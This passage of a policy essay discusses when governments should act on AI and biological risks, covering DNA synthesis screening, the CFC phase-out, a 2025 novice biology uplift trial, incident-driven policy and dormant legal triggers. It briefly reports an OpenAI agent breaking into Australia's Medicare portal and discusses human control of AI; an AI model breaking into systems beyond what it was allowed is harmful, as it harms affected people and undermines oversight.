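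AI may also weaken an older protection, the usual practice of keeping a software flaw secret until a patch is ready. *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline* (Schneier, 2026) quotes a programmer whose agents found a flaw from a rough idea of what it was about. If a rumour is enough to guide an attacker, developers have to finish the patch before any hint gets out.

### Protections have deadlines too

Adaptation can begin after a capability exists, but it has to be working before someone uses the capability to do harm. In 2006, a US government advisory board recommended that the government focus on orders for synthetic DNA. The government published voluntary guidance in 2010. A policy followed in November 2026, 15 months after its deadline, and takes full effect only in October 2027, 21 years after the recommendation.

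Some opportunities to build in safeguards disappear altogether. Laboratories can buy benchtop machines that make DNA on site, without a supplier's checks. Under the new policy, new machines must block any job that a verified screening program has not approved. This control is best built in before a machine leaves the factory. The policy doesn't cover the many machines already in use, and manufacturers don't have to buy them back.

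Defences against a pandemic also take years to put in place. IFP notes that low-income countries waited more than two years for adequate COVID-19 vaccine coverage, even though the rollout was the fastest in history. If a new virus appeared soon, most people would again have to isolate themselves and wait. IFP sees DNA screening as a way to gain time for these slower defences. Delaying a model's release can also gain time for them, but only helps if people use that time, as in the defender-first releases discussed earlier.

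Bernardi and colleagues admit that AI may create problems faster than institutions can solve them, and that some damage may become permanent while they try. They suggest measures even against people losing control to AI systems, such as human approval of major decisions and thorough audits. But these work only while people can still recognise a bad decision and overrule it. The case for waiting is much stronger for harms that outsiders can block, such as a virus that can't be made without ordering DNA, than for harms that might begin inside an AI company.

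### Late control of ozone-depleting chemicals

The ozone layer, which blocks harmful ultraviolet light, is the best historical example for people who favor waiting. When Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in 1974 that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy it, companies were already using these chemicals in spray cans, refrigerators and foam. The United States banned most CFC spray cans in 1978, but other uses grew.

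In 1985 three British scientists reported that ozone over Antarctica was falling steeply every spring, a loss that became known as the ozone hole. In September 1987 governments adopted the Montreal Protocol, which required industrial countries to halve their consumption of the main CFCs by the end of the 1990s. Later agreements required an almost complete phase-out by 1996 in industrial countries and by 2010 in developing ones.

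The United Nations' 2022 scientific assessment projected that ozone would return to its 1980 level around 2040 over most of the world, 2045 over the Arctic and 2066 over the Antarctic.

Controls on CFCs came late but still worked because the damage depended on continued production. CFCs break down over decades, so the ozone layer could recover once factories stopped making them. A few chemical companies made most CFCs, and DuPont alone made about a quarter. Other gases already worked in spray cans, and manufacturers could develop replacements for refrigerators at an acceptable cost. The Montreal Protocol also restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and a later fund helped poorer countries pay for the change.

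Scientists could check compliance by measuring the air. In 2018 they reported an unexpected rise in emissions of one banned CFC and later traced much of it to eastern China. Emissions then fell sharply.

As with CFCs, a few companies make advanced AI chips, so governments can restrict future supplies. Published model weights are different because existing copies never run out. Controls introduced after a capability exists are therefore more promising for harms that need large data centres than for harms that need one copy of a file.

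The delay also did harm. If the forecast is right, ozone over the Antarctic will not recover until almost eighty years after the protocol. But governments did act before the evidence was conclusive, adopting the protocol two weeks before scientists announced results from flights over Antarctica that strongly implicated CFCs in the ozone hole.

### Rules that rest on forecasts

Anyone who writes a rule before a capability exists has to guess how dangerous the capability will be. Bengio and colleagues use the term "evidence dilemma" for the choice between acting on such guesses and waiting for conclusive data. It is closely related to Collingridge's dilemma.

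A biology study shows how far expert guesses can be from the result. In 2025 several AI companies added safeguards to new models because they could not rule out that the models would help novices make biological weapons. That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much leading models helped novices with practical laboratory work (*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, 2026). They gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to complete five tasks resembling the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. A random half could use the internet and leading AI models without the usual safety filters, and the rest had only the internet.

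| Result | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Completed the three core tasks | 5.2 per cent (4 of 77) | 6.6 per cent (5 of 76) |
| What experts and skilled forecasters had predicted | 27 per cent | 12 per cent |
| Kept cells alive and growing, one of the core tasks | 68.8 per cent | 55.3 per cent |

The table shows no statistically significant differences between the two groups. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. A strict rule based on the forecasts would have been justified by an effect that the trial did not find.

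But the trial could easily have missed a real benefit from the models, because so few people finished. If AI had doubled the odds of completing the core tasks, a trial of this size would have had only about a 36 per cent chance of detecting the effect. When Hong and colleagues combined the results from all five tasks, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. People with AI also got further on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

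Participants in the trial also had a fully equipped laboratory and did not have to obtain the materials or combine the separate tasks into a complete project, so their work was easier than a real attack. But an experienced biologist or someone more skilled at using AI might gain more from a model than these novices did. Hong and colleagues warn against treating their result as a worst-case estimate.

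The evidence was also soon out of date. The paper is dated 18 February 2026, six days before Anthropic's staff began using Mythos Preview, and the newest models in the trial were from August 2025. A government that requires such evidence before acting will usually get it after developers have already built more capable models.

The trial is a good reason not to fix a precise danger level in law before anyone has measured it. It is a weaker objection to DNA screening, which doesn't require the government to know how much a particular model helps. IFP cites a British estimate that compulsory screening would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 it cost. That estimate depends on guesses about future pandemics, but the cost is modest even if models are less helpful than people fear.

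### Incidents bring support, sometimes too late

Governments may also find it easier to act after something has gone wrong. The Centre for Future Generations suggests that meaningful international cooperation on AI may become possible only after incidents serious enough to force political leaders to respond.

Mehta and Hopkins use the political scientist John Kingdon's theory of policy windows to explain the progress of DNA screening. A window opens when people recognise a problem, somebody has a solution ready and the politics are favourable. In 2006 a commercial supplier sold a fragment of smallpox DNA without adequate checks, but for years afterwards the federal government mainly issued advice. Mehta and Hopkins count three federal actions on screening between 2006 and 2018, compared with 18 since 2022, after COVID-19 and advances in AI had made the danger more vivid. Congress had still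 not passed a general screening law by November 2026.

AI incidents had a similar effect in autumn 2026. Australia's government began planning stricter rules after an OpenAI agent broke into its Medicare portal, according to Information Age's *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). A spokesman in Brussels responded to incidents involving OpenAI's agents by pointing out that the European Commission could recall models.

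On 30 November the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. The UK Prime Minister's Office, in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), says Britain will use its 2027 G20 presidency to seek a "Manchester Compact" covering human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial uses. Business Quarter's *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (2026) reports that Burnham wants international principles to come before a British AI bill.

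The compact may still be useful even if it takes a year to negotiate, because disclosure and independent checks would apply to each new model. It would probably come too late to keep the hacking skills of November 2026 models away from the public. If open models continue to trail closed ones by four to seven months in hacking, models with those skills will become available to download between late March and late June 2027.

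Waiting for an incident also leaves it to chance which problem gets attention. A series of computer break-ins creates support for rules on hacking, but not necessarily for DNA screening or for limits on models that do AI research. For some dangers, the first clear incident could be catastrophic.

### Powers that wait for a trigger

Legislators can pass a law now that takes effect only when a particular event occurs. The Montreal Protocol has a similar provision that lets its members speed up the cuts for chemicals already on its list without every country ratifying a new agreement, so they could respond as the science became clearer. The EU's recall power also existed before the incidents of 2026, so the spokesman could mention it without waiting for new legislation.

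Dormant powers save the time needed to pass a law, but the government still needs time to prepare to enforce it. Suppose a law takes 18 months to pass and inspectors then take 12 months to recruit and train. A government that starts this process after an incident is ready in 30 months. With a dormant law, it is ready in 12. If the developer plans to publish the model's weights nine months after the incident, the inspectors will be ready three months too late. To be ready in time, the government would also have to recruit them in advance, as part of the capacity-building described earlier.

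The trigger also has to come early enough. A power to block the release of weights is useless if it takes effect only after someone has used those weights in an attack. A capability test during training could trigger it in time, but the government would then have to guess in advance what level of capability is dangerous, which waiting was supposed to avoid. The government could reduce the harm from a wrong guess by having the test trigger a short delay and an independent review instead of a permanent ban.

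Someone must also decide whether the trigger has occurred. If ministers decide, they may hesitate to confront a powerful company, or invoke the power for political reasons. An automatic trigger removes that discretion, but a faulty test could set it off. A law could combine the two by starting the delay automatically and letting a court or an independent board end it early. A faulty test might then cost the developer two weeks of sales, but waiting two weeks for a minister to act on a correct test could allow the weights to go online first.
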